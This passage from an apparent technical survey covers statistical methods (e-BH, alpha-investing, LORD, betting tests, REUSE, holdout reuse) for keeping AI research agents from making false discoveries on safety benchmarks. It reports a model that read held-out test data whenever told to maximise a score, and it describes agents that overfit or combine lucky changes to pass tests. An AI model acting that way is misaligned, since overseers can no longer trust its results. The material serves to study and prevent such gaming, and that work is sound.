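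Ordinary e-BH requires a team to set the maximum number of hypotheses in advance. If the team allows for 100 and the agent tests only 20, the required e-values are five times as large as they would be with a maximum of 20. Using the actual number would avoid this, but an agent that sees detailed results could then stop proposing hypotheses as soon as a true null had a large e-value by chance. Stopping there could keep the threshold low enough for that null to be counted as a discovery.

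The researchers' method, DISCO, limits this problem. In each round, the agent chooses a new or earlier hypothesis and puts a batch of new questions to the model. DISCO converts the resulting p-value into an e-value and multiplies it into that hypothesis's running product. It stops testing a hypothesis once the product reaches 50 or after three rounds. At the end, e-BH uses the number of hypotheses the agent actually tested.

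The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- The stopping limits are fixed in advance.
- The agent learns only which broad range each running total falls into, not the answers themselves.
- The distribution of p-values under the null is known.
- The model's answers don't depend on earlier questions.

In a second version, the agent sees the exact totals and details of the answers, but the guarantee is weaker. The reported results average the two versions and use a form of the guarantee that applies only if no null reaches a total of 50. The researchers expect this condition to hold in about 97% of runs.

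The table compares the average number of true discoveries per run, with the estimated FDR in brackets. The researchers counted a discovery as true if it held up on 100 new questions.

| Method | Text tasks | Image tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent, no statistical test | 4.0 (0.27) | 3.5 (0.53) |
| Investigator agent with e-BH | 3.0 (0.02) | 2.4 (0.10) |
| Round-by-round search with e-BH, maximum number set in advance | 4.4 (0.01) | 4.1 (0.00) |
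| DISCO | 7.1 (0.00) | 6.9 (0.01) |
| Round-by-round search, each hypothesis tested separately | 7.9 (0.01) | 5.9 (0.01) |

DISCO made more discoveries than the other methods with an FDR guarantee, although they all made only about one true discovery each on a task about drawing reflections. The last method has no such guarantee but did about as well as DISCO. It failed to control the FDR in simulations where real patterns were rare, a setting closer to the running example's base rate of 5%.

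DISCO would be harder to use on safety interventions. Its agents only need to put new questions to an existing model, while every intervention requires a modified model and often a new training run. Each round also needs new data, because the product of e-values from repeated runs on the same 1,000 prompts is generally not an e-value.

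## Testing interventions as they arrive: alpha-investing and anytime-valid tests

BH needs every p-value in a sweep before it can accept any candidate. But in many sweeps, nobody fixes the number of candidates in advance, and the agents decide on each one as soon as they have scored it because later proposals build on the accepted candidates. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (Javanmard and Montanari, 2016) defines this as the online testing problem, in which the p-value cutoff for each test, called its level, may depend only on earlier decisions.

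Rerunning BH after every new candidate does not solve the problem, because earlier results can change. If only one p-value is small, it has to be below 0.05 after one test, 0.025 after two and 0.05/t after t tests. A candidate can therefore pass early and fail later, when the agents have already built on it. If the team instead keeps everything that passes on arrival, and none of 2,000 candidates works, the chance of at least one false discovery is at least 34% instead of 5%. Running BH separately on each day's candidates also fails. If no candidate works, the chance of at least one false discovery reaches 64% after 20 days.

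*Alpha-spending* is the simplest valid alternative. The team divides the 5% among the tests in advance, for example half for the first test, a quarter for the second and an eighth for the third. By the union bound, the FWER is at most 5% however long the sweep runs. But the significance levels shrink quickly, so in the running example the chance of detecting a real 3-point improvement is below 20% at the tenth test and about 1% at the twentieth.

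### Alpha-investing

In *Alpha-Investing* (Foster and Stine, 2008), the team starts with a small budget for false discoveries, called *alpha-wealth*. Before each test, it chooses a significance level a such that a/(1 − a) is no more than its current wealth. If the candidate fails, the team loses that amount. If the candidate passes, the team's wealth grows, usually by the target rate α. The starting wealth is usually α(1 − α), and testing stops if the wealth reaches zero (*Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration*, 2016).

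This controls the *modified false discovery rate* (mFDR), which *Generalized Alpha Investing* (2013) writes with a constant η:

mFDR = (expected false discoveries) / (expected discoveries + η)

The starting wealth is αη, and η is usually set to 1 − α. The expected number of false discoveries is then at most α if no candidate works.

The proof uses the quantity αR − V − W, where R is the number of discoveries, V the number of false ones and W the wealth. A null passes with probability a, which raises αR and W by α each and V by 1, so the quantity falls by 1. It fails with probability 1 − a, and the quantity then rises by a/(1 − a). The average change is therefore −a + a = 0. For a real improvement, the quantity stays the same after a pass and rises after a failure. Its expected value therefore never drops below its starting value of −αη. Since W can't be negative, the expected value of V is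 at most α times the expected value of R + η.

The mFDR is a weaker criterion than the FDR, as Foster and Stine acknowledge. Suppose half of all sweeps make 100 true discoveries each and the other half make one false discovery each. The FDR is 50%, because the false share is 0% in half the sweeps and 100% in the rest. The mFDR is about 1%, because the sweeps with 100 discoveries dominate the ratio.

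The next table follows ten invented p-values with α = 5%. The team always risks half its wealth, so each failure halves it.

| Test | Wealth before | Level | p-value | Result | Wealth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0475 | 0.0232 | 0.31 | fails | 0.0238 |
| 2 | 0.0238 | 0.0117 | 0.08 | fails | 0.0119 |
| 3 | 0.0119 | 0.0059 | 0.52 | fails | 0.0059 |
| 4 | 0.0059 | 0.0030 | 0.74 | fails | 0.0030 |
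| 5 | 0.0030 | 0.0015 | 0.002 | fails | 0.0015 |
| 6 | 0.0015 | 0.0007 | 0.0004 | discovery | 0.0515 |
| 7 | 0.0515 | 0.0251 | 0.19 | fails | 0.0257 |
| 8 | 0.0257 | 0.0127 | 0.03 | fails | 0.0129 |
| 9 | 0.0129 | 0.0064 | 0.61 | fails | 0.0064 |
| 10 | 0.0064 | 0.0032 | 0.44 | fails | 0.0032 |

Candidate 5 would have passed any of the first four tests, but it arrived when the wealth was low. If candidates 5 and 6 had swapped places, candidate 6 would have passed at a level of 0.0015, the wealth would have risen to 0.053, and candidate 5 would then have passed easily. BH at 5%, which ignores order, accepts both.

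Testing the most promising ideas first can therefore help a team. Javanmard and Montanari found that online procedures can even have higher power than batch methods when few of the hypothesized effects are real and the likeliest are tested first. But a team can also abuse the dependence on order by testing variants of a known fix. Each variant that passes adds another 0.05 to the error budget, so 100 of them would allow about five false discoveries, as they did under BH.

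Halving the wealth is a poor strategy when real improvements are rare. At the running example's base rate of 5%, the first real improvement arrives after 19 nulls on average, by which point the significance level has fallen to about 0.00000005. If the candidates come in random order, about 72% of sweeps would make no discovery at all.

### LORD, SAFFRON and ADDIS

Later procedures spend the budget more slowly. Javanmard and Montanari's LORD, short for "levels based on recent discovery", starts with a fixed sequence of shares γ₁, γ₂, γ₃ and so on, which never increase and which add up to 1. The sequence spreads the starting wealth W₀ over the tests from the first onwards, and it spreads each reward over the tests after the discovery that earned it. An improved version, LORD++, sets the level of test t at

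γₜW₀ + (α − W₀)γₜ₋ᵣ₁ + α(γₜ₋ᵣ₂ + γₜ₋ᵣ₃ + …)

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the tests that produced discoveries before test t. The levels always add up to at most α times the number of discoveries, or α if there are none. Because the sum of the levels limits the expected number of false discoveries, this is an online counterpart of BH's estimate of the false share.

The table shows the chance of detecting a real 3-point improvement if no earlier test has succeeded. LORD here uses a standard sequence from the literature and a starting wealth of 0.025.

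| Test | Halving the wealth | LORD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 50% |
| 10 | 18% | 23% |
| 20 | 1% | 19% |
| 100 | nearly 0% | 10% |
| 1,000 | nearly 0% | 4% |

If 100 of the 2,000 candidates are real improvements, LORD++ would find nothing in less than 1% of sweeps. With only 20 real improvements, it would find nothing in more than a third of sweeps, whereas BH at 5% would find about five on average.

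A team that knows the sweep will stop by 2,000 tests can spread its starting wealth and each later reward evenly over 2,000 tests. If it starts with wealth α, each test's significance level equals Bonferroni's cutoff multiplied by the number of discoveries so far, or Bonferroni's cutoff itself before the first discovery. This finds about 30 of the 100 real improvements, compared with 15 for Bonferroni and 50 for BH at 5%. Much of the shortfall against BH comes from rewards left unused when the sweep ends. For a discovery at test 1,500, only a quarter of the reward is used.

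LORD deducts each test's significance level from the error budget, as if every candidate were null. *SAFFRON* deducts less for real improvements. It uses a threshold λ, often 0.5, and deducts nothing when the p-value is at or below λ and 1/(1 − λ) times the level when it is above. An exact null has a p-value above λ with probability 1 − λ, so its average deduction is the same as under LORD. Real improvements usually have p-values below λ, so they usually use none of the budget. The method applies Storey's estimate of the share of nulls one test at a time. It helps most when many candidates work. If only 5% work, it saves only about 5% of the budget.

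Harmful candidates make SAFFRON worse than LORD because their p-values are close to 1. *ADDIS*, which Jinjin Tian and Aaditya Ramdas proposed in 2019, discards p-values above a second threshold τ at no charge. It charges level/(τ − λ) for a p-value between λ and τ, and nothing for one at or below λ. If 400 of the 1,900 nulls raised the unsafe rate by 2 points, SAFFRON with λ = 0.5 would spend 14% more than LORD for the same levels, and ADDIS with λ = 0.25 and τ = 0.5 would spend 23% less than LORD. A safety sweep could easily contain this many harmful candidates, since about a third of the website changes at Microsoft made their metric significantly worse.

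### Agents that work in parallel

These rules assume that each test ends before the next begins, but a sweep may run 100 agents at once. Suppose all 100 start before any result arrives, and each uses the first level in the ten-test table, 0.0232. If no candidate works, the chance of at least one false discovery is about 90%.

*Asynchronous Online Testing of Multiple Hypotheses* (Zrnic, Ramdas and Jordan, 2018) handles overlapping tests by treating every unfinished test as if it had failed to reject its null hypothesis. The team deducts from its error budget when a test starts and adds any reward for a discovery when the test ends. As more tests run in parallel, the procedure approaches alpha-spending, because the team must set most of its significance levels before any reward arrives.

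Their simulations show why this caution is necessary. They tested 1,000 hypotheses with a target FDR of 5%, and each real effect was three standard errors, as in the running example. When tests lasted about 150 steps on average, a naive version of LORD that ignored unfinished tests controlled the FDR only if at least 40% of the hypotheses were real. The corrected versions of LORD and SAFFRON lost power as tests overlapped more.

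For a benchmark of fixed size, a simpler solution is to put finished candidates in a queue and assign levels in that order, because the agents need a level only when they compare the finished score with the cutoff. Zrnic and colleagues note that ordinary online procedures are sufficient if every test needs its level only at the end. The order must not depend on the scores, so an agent can't hold back a promising candidate until the wealth is high. The queue doesn't work for a test that stops early when the evidence is strong, because that test needs its level at the start.

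Another option is to test interventions in batches. The survey *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (2022) describes procedures that test one batch after another and have higher power than fully online ones. Unlike running BH afresh every day, these procedures adjust each batch's budget based on earlier batches.

The guarantees rest on different assumptions about the null candidates' p-values.

| Procedure | Error rate controlled | What the null p-values must satisfy |
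|---|---|---|
| Alpha-spending with fixed levels | FWER | Each is valid by itself, under any dependence |
| Alpha-investing and LORD | mFDR | Each is valid given all earlier decisions |
| LORD | FDR | Each is independent of all other p-values |
| SAFFRON | mFDR | Each is valid given all earlier decisions and which earlier p-values were at or below λ |
| SAFFRON | FDR | Each is independent of all other p-values |
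| ADDIS | FDR | Each is independent of all others and, among p-values below any threshold, no more likely to be small than a uniform one |
| Asynchronous LORD and SAFFRON | mFDR | Each is valid given the results known when its test ends, and unrelated to how long the test takes |

A shared baseline violates most of these conditions, because once early nulls pass, the next null is more likely to pass. Zrnic and colleagues prove that an older procedure, LOND, controls the FDR under the positive dependence that a shared baseline creates. LOND multiplies αγₜ by the number of discoveries so far, or by 1 if there are none. When the team spreads its budget evenly over 2,000 tests, LOND is identical to the version of LORD++ that finds about 30 real improvements, so that version also controls the FDR with a shared baseline.

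The mFDR condition also allows a team using LORD or alpha-investing to retest a failed candidate with the same p-value once the team's wealth has recovered. The second test remains valid because, if the null is true, knowing only that it was not rejected at a low level makes a small p-value less likely. The team must choose which failures to retest without looking at their p-values. Retrying candidate 5 in the table because its p-value was 0.002 would break the guarantee.

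### Measured power in a simulated research stream

*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) simulated an automated research system that tests 2,000 hypotheses in sequence, 10% of which are true. The target FDR was 5%, and the results are averages over 100 runs. The last two rows add the expected results of batch corrections, calculated from the same distribution of p-values.

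| Method | FDR | Real effects found |
|---|---|---|
| No correction, 5% | 41% | 64% |
| LORD, 5% | 1.1% | 29% |
| BH, 5% | 4.5% | 40% |
| Bonferroni, 5% | 0.1% | 20% |

LORD loses 35 percentage points of power. BH would lose 24 of those too, and the other 11 come from deciding in sequence with these settings. LORD's FDR is far below the target partly because LORD spreads its wealth over an endless stream of tests, so only about a third of the starting wealth, and less than a third of each reward, becomes available within 2,000 tests.

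The simulation used no agents. A program drew the p-values from known distributions, so the result shows that the accounting works when the p-values are valid. In one of Sargsyan's case studies, the p-values were not valid because they came from a common t-test that treats overlapping portions of the same data as independent. Three of five proposed improvements to a classifier passed LORD's strict levels, but none passed a valid test on separate held-out data. In a check with no real effects, the t-test rejected the null hypothesis 37% of the time at the 5% level, compared with 4.9% for the valid test.

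Sargsyan's software prevents an agent from running a test without updating the error budget. It also gives every hypothesis its own held-out data, so the running example would need 2 million different prompts instead of 1,000. A separate experiment tested whether generated code would avoid using held-out data. When instructed to maximize the validation score using any available data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote code that read the held-out file in every working attempt. The same code could not reach the file when run in a sandbox that removed it.

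### Repeated looks at one candidate

An agent can also produce a false discovery from a single candidate by checking its score repeatedly and stopping when the result looks good. If the agent applies a one-sided 5% test after each of five equal batches of new prompts, an intervention with no effect passes about 13% of the time. The rate rises to about 17% with ten batches and approaches 100% if the agent can continue indefinitely.

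A *betting test* removes this problem. The tester starts with a capital of 1 and looks only at prompts on which the candidate and the baseline disagree. Before each one, the tester bets a fraction f of the capital that the candidate will be the safe one. The capital is multiplied by 1 + f after a win and by 1 − f after a loss. If the candidate has no effect, wins and losses are equally likely, so the average multiplier is

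½(1 + f) + ½(1 − f) = 1

The expected capital therefore stays at 1, which makes the capital an e-value. Suppose the tester stops betting as soon as the capital reaches 20. Stopping a fair game early does not change its average, so the expected capital is still 1. If the probability of reaching 20 is q, those cases alone contribute at least 20q to the average, so 20q ≤ 1 and q is at most 5%. In general, the probability of ever reaching 1/α is at most α, however often the tester checks the results. This is *Ville's inequality*.

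The tester may also abandon a weak candidate at any time, because giving up can only reduce the chance of a false discovery. POPPER, the hypothesis-testing agent described in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, applies the same principle to a series of different experiments. It converts each experiment's p-value into an e-value, multiplies the e-values and accepts the hypothesis once the product is large enough.

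The fraction f determines which improvements the test can find. With f = 0.3, the candidate that won 65 of its 100 disagreements ends with capital of 1.3⁶⁵ × 0.7³⁵, or about 97, well above 20. With f = 0.5, it ends with only about 8, although its capital may have passed 20 along the way. At that fraction, a candidate has to win more than 63% of its disagreements for its capital to grow in the long run, so a smaller but real improvement would usually fail even with unlimited data.

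A real improvement in the running example wins 65% of its disagreements on average. Over 1,000 prompts, a betting test with f = 0.3 would detect it roughly 80% of the time, and one with f = 0.5 about two-thirds of the time. The ordinary test detects it 91% of the time, but only if the agent checks the results only once.

### PACE: a betting test for self-modifying agents

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) applied this test to agents that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a second model proposes a change to the agent's prompt. A greedy agent keeps the change if the new prompt scores higher on a small development set. PACE instead compares the old and new prompts on the same items, with f = 0.5, and keeps the change only if the capital reaches 20.

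The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, mostly on school mathematics problems. The development set had 40 items, and a separate set of 120 was used to check whether each change had really helped. In the first experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a large, known improvement.

| Model | Rule | Changes kept per run | Share that did not help | Final accuracy gain |
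|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Greedy | 3.4 | 42% | 57 points |
| 1.5 billion | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 57 points |
| 3 billion | Greedy | 3.0 | 30% | 54 points |
| 3 billion | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 74 points |

The 20-point difference on the larger model is within the variation between runs. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of items matched PACE on all three measures for both models, so the benefit here came from using a significance test of either kind. PACE used about 18% fewer evaluations than the greedy rule on the smaller model.

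In the second experiment, no large improvement was available, and the agents' answers varied randomly. Greedy agents kept 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72–100% did not help, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE kept two changes across nine runs, and neither appeared to help.

These results come from one independent researcher, with three to five random seeds per experiment and a single family of small, dated models. None of the tasks measured safety. The size of the development set also limits what PACE can find. With f = 0.5, PACE needs at least eight straight wins to reach 20, since 1.5⁷ is about 17. A change must therefore be at least eight items ahead when the test stops, which is 20 percentage points on a set of 40, so a 3-point safety improvement would have almost no chance of passing.

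ZayxShawn also tried a version that controlled the FDR across rounds. It missed the real improvement entirely at a 1% target and found only part of it with 20 development items. ZayxShawn concludes that a correction across rounds is unnecessary and too cautious, because PACE already limits the error of each decision to 5%.

That conclusion does not hold for a large sweep. ZayxShawn acknowledges that the guarantee covers each decision, not the whole run. In the running example, with new prompts for every candidate and f = 0.3, the betting test would accept roughly 80 of the 100 real improvements and 70 of the 1,900 nulls. Nearly half of the accepted candidates would be null, only slightly better than the 51% without correction. Reusing the same items while the agent learns from earlier results could make this worse, because the coin-flip assumption may then fail.

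The small development set also helps explain why PACE made so few errors. A useless change that alters the verdict on 10 of the 40 items can pass only by winning the first eight disagreements, which has a 1 in 256 chance. With 100 disagreements per candidate, as in the running example, the chance of passing is close to 4%.

A team can combine the two methods to get both kinds of protection. Before each test, alpha-investing or LORD sets a level, and the betting test accepts the candidate only if its capital reaches 1 divided by that level. A stricter level takes more data. With f = 0.3, a real improvement in the running example needs about 660 prompts on average to reach a capital of 20, which corresponds to a level of 0.05. It needs about 1,800 for a level of 0.0003, and 2,300 for Bonferroni's cutoff across 2,000 tests. ZayxShawn's corrected version had at most 40 items, so its failure is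 better evidence that the development set was too small than that a correction is unnecessary.

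## Reusing one benchmark while agents learn from its results

If an agent uses earlier scores to design an intervention and then tests it on the same prompts, the p-value is invalid, even after correcting for the number of tests.

Suppose an agent tries 40 small changes on the 1,000-prompt benchmark. Each alters the verdict on five prompts, no two alter the same prompt, and none has any effect on average. None can pass a strict test, since even five wins out of five gives a p-value of 0.03. But about 20 win at least three of their five prompts. The agent combines those 20 into a 41st candidate, which differs from the baseline on 100 prompts and wins about 69, for a measured gain of almost 4 points and a p-value of about 0.0001. Bonferroni's cutoff for 41 tests is 0.0012, so the combination passes even though its true effect is zero.

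The count of 41 tests is correct, and a larger count would not help much. On a benchmark with room for four times as many changes, the combination's gain would double from 3.75 to 7.5 standard errors, while Bonferroni's cutoff would rise only from 3.0 to 3.4.

An agent can avoid the problem by testing each candidate on new prompts, but a long sweep would need very many of them. The alternative is to reuse the same prompts and limit what the agent learns from them.

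### Revealing less about each score

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a reusable holdout, a way to test repeatedly on data set aside for testing. The analyst can explore one set of data freely but can use the second set only through a program called Thresholdout. The analyst submits a quantity measured on the open data, such as a candidate's unsafe rate. If the hidden data give nearly the same value, the program only confirms the match. Otherwise it returns an estimate with random noise added. The method comes from differential privacy, a technique for releasing statistics that depend very little on any single data point.

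The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as the analyst gets no more overfitted results than roughly the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes a later alternative, treats this condition as a limitation.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied a narrower problem: teams in a machine-learning competition can overfit to the data behind a public leaderboard by repeatedly submitting predictions and seeing their scores. Their algorithm publishes a new score, rounded to a multiple of a set margin, only if it beats the team's previous best by at least that margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With a margin of 1 point, the 40 small changes would all have received the same score, because none could gain more than half a point.

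With ordinary leaderboards, the worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of submissions k. The Ladder's error is at most of the order of

(log k / n)^(1/3)

where n is the number of test examples. When Blum and Hardt simulated an attack on both systems, the ordinary leaderboard quickly became inaccurate and the Ladder showed only a small bias. On real submissions from one competition, the two leaderboards did not differ significantly, and little overfitting had occurred in the first place.

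These guarantees are too weak for small benchmarks. With 1,000 prompts and 2,000 candidates, even the best choice of margin only guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the Ladder's best score is within about 36 percentage points of the truth. Giving each agent separate feedback weakens the guarantee further. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of examples sufficient for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A team whose agents share their results should therefore treat the agents as one participant.

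### Correcting for every possible history

Counting what the agent could have learned gives a more useful guarantee. Dwork and colleagues show that if everything the benchmark has revealed fits in k bits, it can lead the agent to at most 2^k different next steps. If an ordinary test of each possible step has an error probability of β, the union bound limits the probability of any error to 2^k × β.

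The argument is easiest to apply when the agent learns only whether the team kept or rejected each candidate:

1. Fix everything else that influences the agent, including its random choices, its other data and the starting model.
2. The first candidate is now determined. The second depends only on the first decision, so there are two possible second candidates, four possible third candidates and so on.
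3. None of these possible candidates depends on the benchmark prompts in any other way, so each has a valid p-value.
4. Correct for all of them, including those the agent never reaches. The correction then covers whichever path the agent takes.

After t − 1 decisions there are 2^(t − 1) possible histories, which would be hopeless for a long run. But most candidates fail, and the number of histories with exactly p acceptances is much smaller:

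C(t − 1, p) = the number of ways to choose p rounds out of t − 1

After 99 decisions, there is one possible history with no acceptances, 99 with one acceptance and 156,849 with three. The agent therefore learns very little from a long series of rejections, while each acceptance greatly increases the number of histories to correct for. In the opening example, the agent would have received 40 rejections and could not have identified the 20 lucky changes.

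### How REUSE divides the error budget

Sun and colleagues turned this argument into a procedure called REUSE, published in September 2026. In each round, an agent proposes up to K candidates, and REUSE compares them with the current system on a fixed evaluation set. The agent learns only which candidate REUSE accepted, if any. An acceptance also identifies one of K candidates, so there are C(t − 1, p) × K^p possible histories with p acceptances before round t. The error probability allowed for each comparison is

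δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1)]

The last two factors in the denominator cancel the number of histories and candidates. The first two spread α over all rounds and all numbers of acceptances, since 1/[t(t + 1)] sums to 1 over all t. REUSE uses half of δ for the paired sign test and half for a lower bound on the size of the improvement. With α = 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that every accepted change in the whole run truly improves on the version it replaced.

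The table shows the measured gain, in percentage points, that a candidate would need on the running example's benchmark, where one standard error is 1 point. The Bonferroni correction here covers 200 rounds of eight candidates.

| Stage of the run | REUSE, eight candidates tested per round | REUSE, one candidate tested per round | Bonferroni, 1,600 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, nothing accepted | 3.2 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
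| Round 2, one accepted | 4.2 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Round 5, three accepted | 5.8 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Round 200, nothing accepted | 5.4 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

In the first round with eight candidates, REUSE's p-value cutoff is 0.00078, which is 25 times Bonferroni's 0.000031. A real 3-point improvement would pass 44% of the time under REUSE and 16% under Bonferroni. With eight candidates, this advantage disappears after one acceptance. If the agent instead uses separate development data to pick one candidate per round (K = 1), REUSE is less strict than Bonferroni for the first four acceptances, provided they come in consecutive rounds.

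Sun and colleagues also derive the smallest true improvement that REUSE can reliably detect on a large evaluation set:

minimum detectable improvement = √(2d × ln(2/δ) / n)

where d is the share of the n test items on which the two systems disagree. In the running example with one candidate per round, this is 3.2 points in round 1 and 4.8 points in round 5 after three acceptances. Both are somewhat higher than the cutoffs in the table because the formula is an approximation for very small error levels.

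REUSE needs a very large number of prompts in a long sweep that accepts many improvements. After 2,000 rounds and 50 acceptances, detecting a further 3-point improvement would take about 57,000 prompts, even with one candidate per round. REUSE is therefore better suited to a run that accepts a few large improvements than to one that accepts dozens of small ones.

Sun and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of acceptance rules, the cutoff must rise at some minimum rate. If it rises more slowly, an agent that sees only decisions can force a false acceptance. The agent attaches a different useless change to each of several small real improvements. When one of these pairs is accepted, the agent learns that the useless change happened to suit the benchmark. It finally submits all the lucky changes together, much like the 41st candidate. The proof uses graded scores, so it does not establish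 the same limit for every pass-or-fail benchmark.

### REUSE in a live experiment

The experiment used Covertype, a dataset for predicting the type of forest on a plot of land. In each of 200 rounds, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, proposed up to eight changes to a conventional machine-learning program. Sun and colleagues ran every method with 30 random seeds and used 50,000 examples that no method could access to estimate the true effect of each accepted change. They called an acceptance false if the change did not improve accuracy on those examples.

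| Method | False / all acceptances, 2,000 items | Final gain in points, 2,000 items | False / all acceptances, 10,000 items | Final gain in points, 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of eight, no test | 75 / 390 | 7.04 | 71 / 426 | 7.19 |
| "PACE-style" | 4 / 193 | 6.45 | 3 / 243 | 7.23 |
| Bonferroni | 0 / 38 | 2.35 | 0 / 194 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 / 97 | 7.02 | 0 / 177 | 7.19 |

With 2,000 items, REUSE matched the final gain of the untested rule with no false acceptances, while Bonferroni achieved a third of that gain. With 10,000 items, Bonferroni's gain was nearly as large as REUSE's. The "PACE-style" method is a stand-in that applies an ordinary 5% test to the whole evaluation set, so these results don't measure PACE's betting test.

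Much of REUSE's advantage over Bonferroni seems to come from a difference in the set-up. Only REUSE screened candidates on 20,000 development examples before using the evaluation set, and its round count t included only the rounds in which it used that set. The other methods tested every candidate in every round. In a separate set of ten runs, REUSE made about four tests on the evaluation set per run and accepted about three candidates.

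With 2,000 items, a variant of REUSE that tested one candidate in every round accepted 1.0 candidates per run, compared with 1.3 for Bonferroni. With 10,000 items, the variant accepted 3.3 and Bonferroni 6.5. Sun and colleagues did not try Bonferroni with the same screening. Testing one screened candidate in each of 200 rounds would have lowered Bonferroni's cutoff from 4.0 to 3.5 standard errors.

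The test on the evaluation set helped prevent false acceptances when screening was weak. Another ten runs used a development set cut to 500 examples and let through any candidate that scored better on it. REUSE then rejected all nine candidates that offered no true improvement and accepted 47 others. Without the test, the same process made six false acceptances.

All this evidence comes from one classification task and one small model proposing changes. Sun and colleagues mention safety only as a possible extension.

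### Why heavily used benchmarks often stay informative

Experience with public benchmarks is more reassuring than the theory. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) summarizes two 2019 studies of the effects of years of reuse. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard image-recognition benchmarks, and found that accuracy dropped but improvements on the old sets largely carried over. Roelofs and colleagues compared public leaderboards with final rankings on separate data in more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

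Bertran and colleagues suggest that successful strategies are simple enough to describe in a few words, which leaves little room for details about particular test items. They tested this with Claude Opus agents on eight datasets covering tables, text, images and reward modelling (training a model to predict which answers people prefer).

In the first experiment, an agent improved a model over up to several hundred rounds, seeing only the model's score on a validation set. A second agent compressed the strategy into at most 32 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A third agent then rebuilt the model from that description and the training data, without the validation set. The rebuilt model came within 5% of the original score, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. With an empty description, the third agent only reached about the level of the first agent's first attempt.

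In the second experiment, the agent learned only whether each model beat the best so far. It did as well as or slightly better than an agent that saw full scores on all eight datasets. Hiding the scores may therefore do little harm to performance, although the agents could still learn from the training data.

One-bit feedback also makes it possible to bound the error by counting the possible feedback histories. Bertran and colleagues allowed at most 50 attempts and seven improvements. With 5,000 validation examples, the basic bound on the error was 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 points at the seventh, when there were about 14 million possible histories. The observed validation and holdout accuracies differed by 0 to 1.9 points.

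The 32-token descriptions give a much weaker guarantee. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the bound on 5,000 examples is about 20 points, because it allows for every possible string of tokens. The evidence for compression therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the agents overfit by telling them to maximize validation performance above all else and letting them read the validation examples and answers. For several tasks, they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. Agents given 128-token descriptions failed to reproduce the validation result at every one of those 38 checkpoints and at six of the other 64.

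This shows that a failed reproduction can expose severe overfitting, but not how much overfitting repeated scores alone can cause, because these agents trained directly on the validation data. The check is also too coarse for small gains. For a model that gives safe answers to 80% of prompts, a 5% tolerance is 4 percentage points, which is more than the effect of a real improvement in the running example.

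### Small bias can hide many false steps

The two sets of results are compatible because benchmark studies mostly test whether the total improvement survives on new data, while REUSE tests whether every accepted change was real. In the Covertype experiment with 2,000 items, 19% of the untested rule's acceptances were false, yet the evaluation set overstated its final gain by only 0.43 points out of about 7.5, because the large improvements were real and the false ones did little damage. With 10,000 items, the overstatement fell to 0.15 points, but 17% of the acceptances were still false.

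A team that only wants a better final model may therefore be able to reuse a benchmark heavily without much harm, especially if the benchmark is large and the agents see only scores. If the team wants to claim that a particular intervention works, or to use that intervention on another model, it needs protection against each false discovery. The theory also covers agents that exploit every lucky result, as in the opening example, whereas the agents in the compression experiments mostly chose among familiar methods with large effects.

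Neither study measured a safety metric. The closest task came from Bertran and colleagues, who trained a reward model on pairs of answers that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. The reward model passed the 32-token check at all four checkpoints, but its score measured how well it predicted people's preferences, not how often a model gives unsafe answers.

Safety benchmarks also tend to be much smaller. The validation sets in the main compression experiments had at least 5,000 examples, while the safety benchmarks in Chen and colleagues' study averaged around 200. If the 0.43-point overstatement at 2,000 items grew in proportion to the standard error, it would be about 1.4 points at 200 items.

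The model behind the agent may also have seen a public safety benchmark's prompts in training. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that such memorization would bypass their limits on feedback. It would also violate REUSE's assumption that the evaluation set is independent of everything else that shapes the search. Agents working on safety often need to read unsafe answers to understand why a model failed. A team can give them a separate set of development prompts for this, and return only keep-or-reject decisions from an unpublished evaluation set.

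## Screening many candidates, then confirming a few on new data

REUSE protects a benchmark while agents are still learning from it. A two-stage design lets the agents learn whatever they can from one set of prompts and keeps another set unused until the search is over. It has three steps:

1. Score every candidate on the existing benchmark and keep those that pass a lenient cutoff, such as an uncorrected 5% test.
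2. Freeze the shortlist, including the trained models, the metric, the number of new prompts and the correction.
3. Score the shortlisted candidates on the unused prompts and apply Bonferroni or BH, counting only the tests in this step.

In the running example, 186 of the 2,000 candidates reach the shortlist, including 91 real improvements and 95 nulls. The Bonferroni cutoff for the confirmation is 0.05/186 = 0.00027, about 11 times as lenient as the cutoff for the whole sweep.

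### Why the correction can ignore the rest of the sweep

Suppose the screen leaves a shortlist of s candidates. The new prompts are a random sample that had no influence on the screen, so each null on the shortlist still passes with probability at most α/s. By the union bound, the chance of at least one false discovery is at most s × α/s = α. This bound holds for every shortlist the screen could have produced, so it also holds on average over them.

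The argument does not depend on how the agents chose the shortlist. They may have adapted every candidate to the old prompts, run tests that nobody counted, or picked favourites by intuition. A poor screen fills the shortlist with candidates that have no effect and reduces statistical power, but it can't raise the FWER above α.

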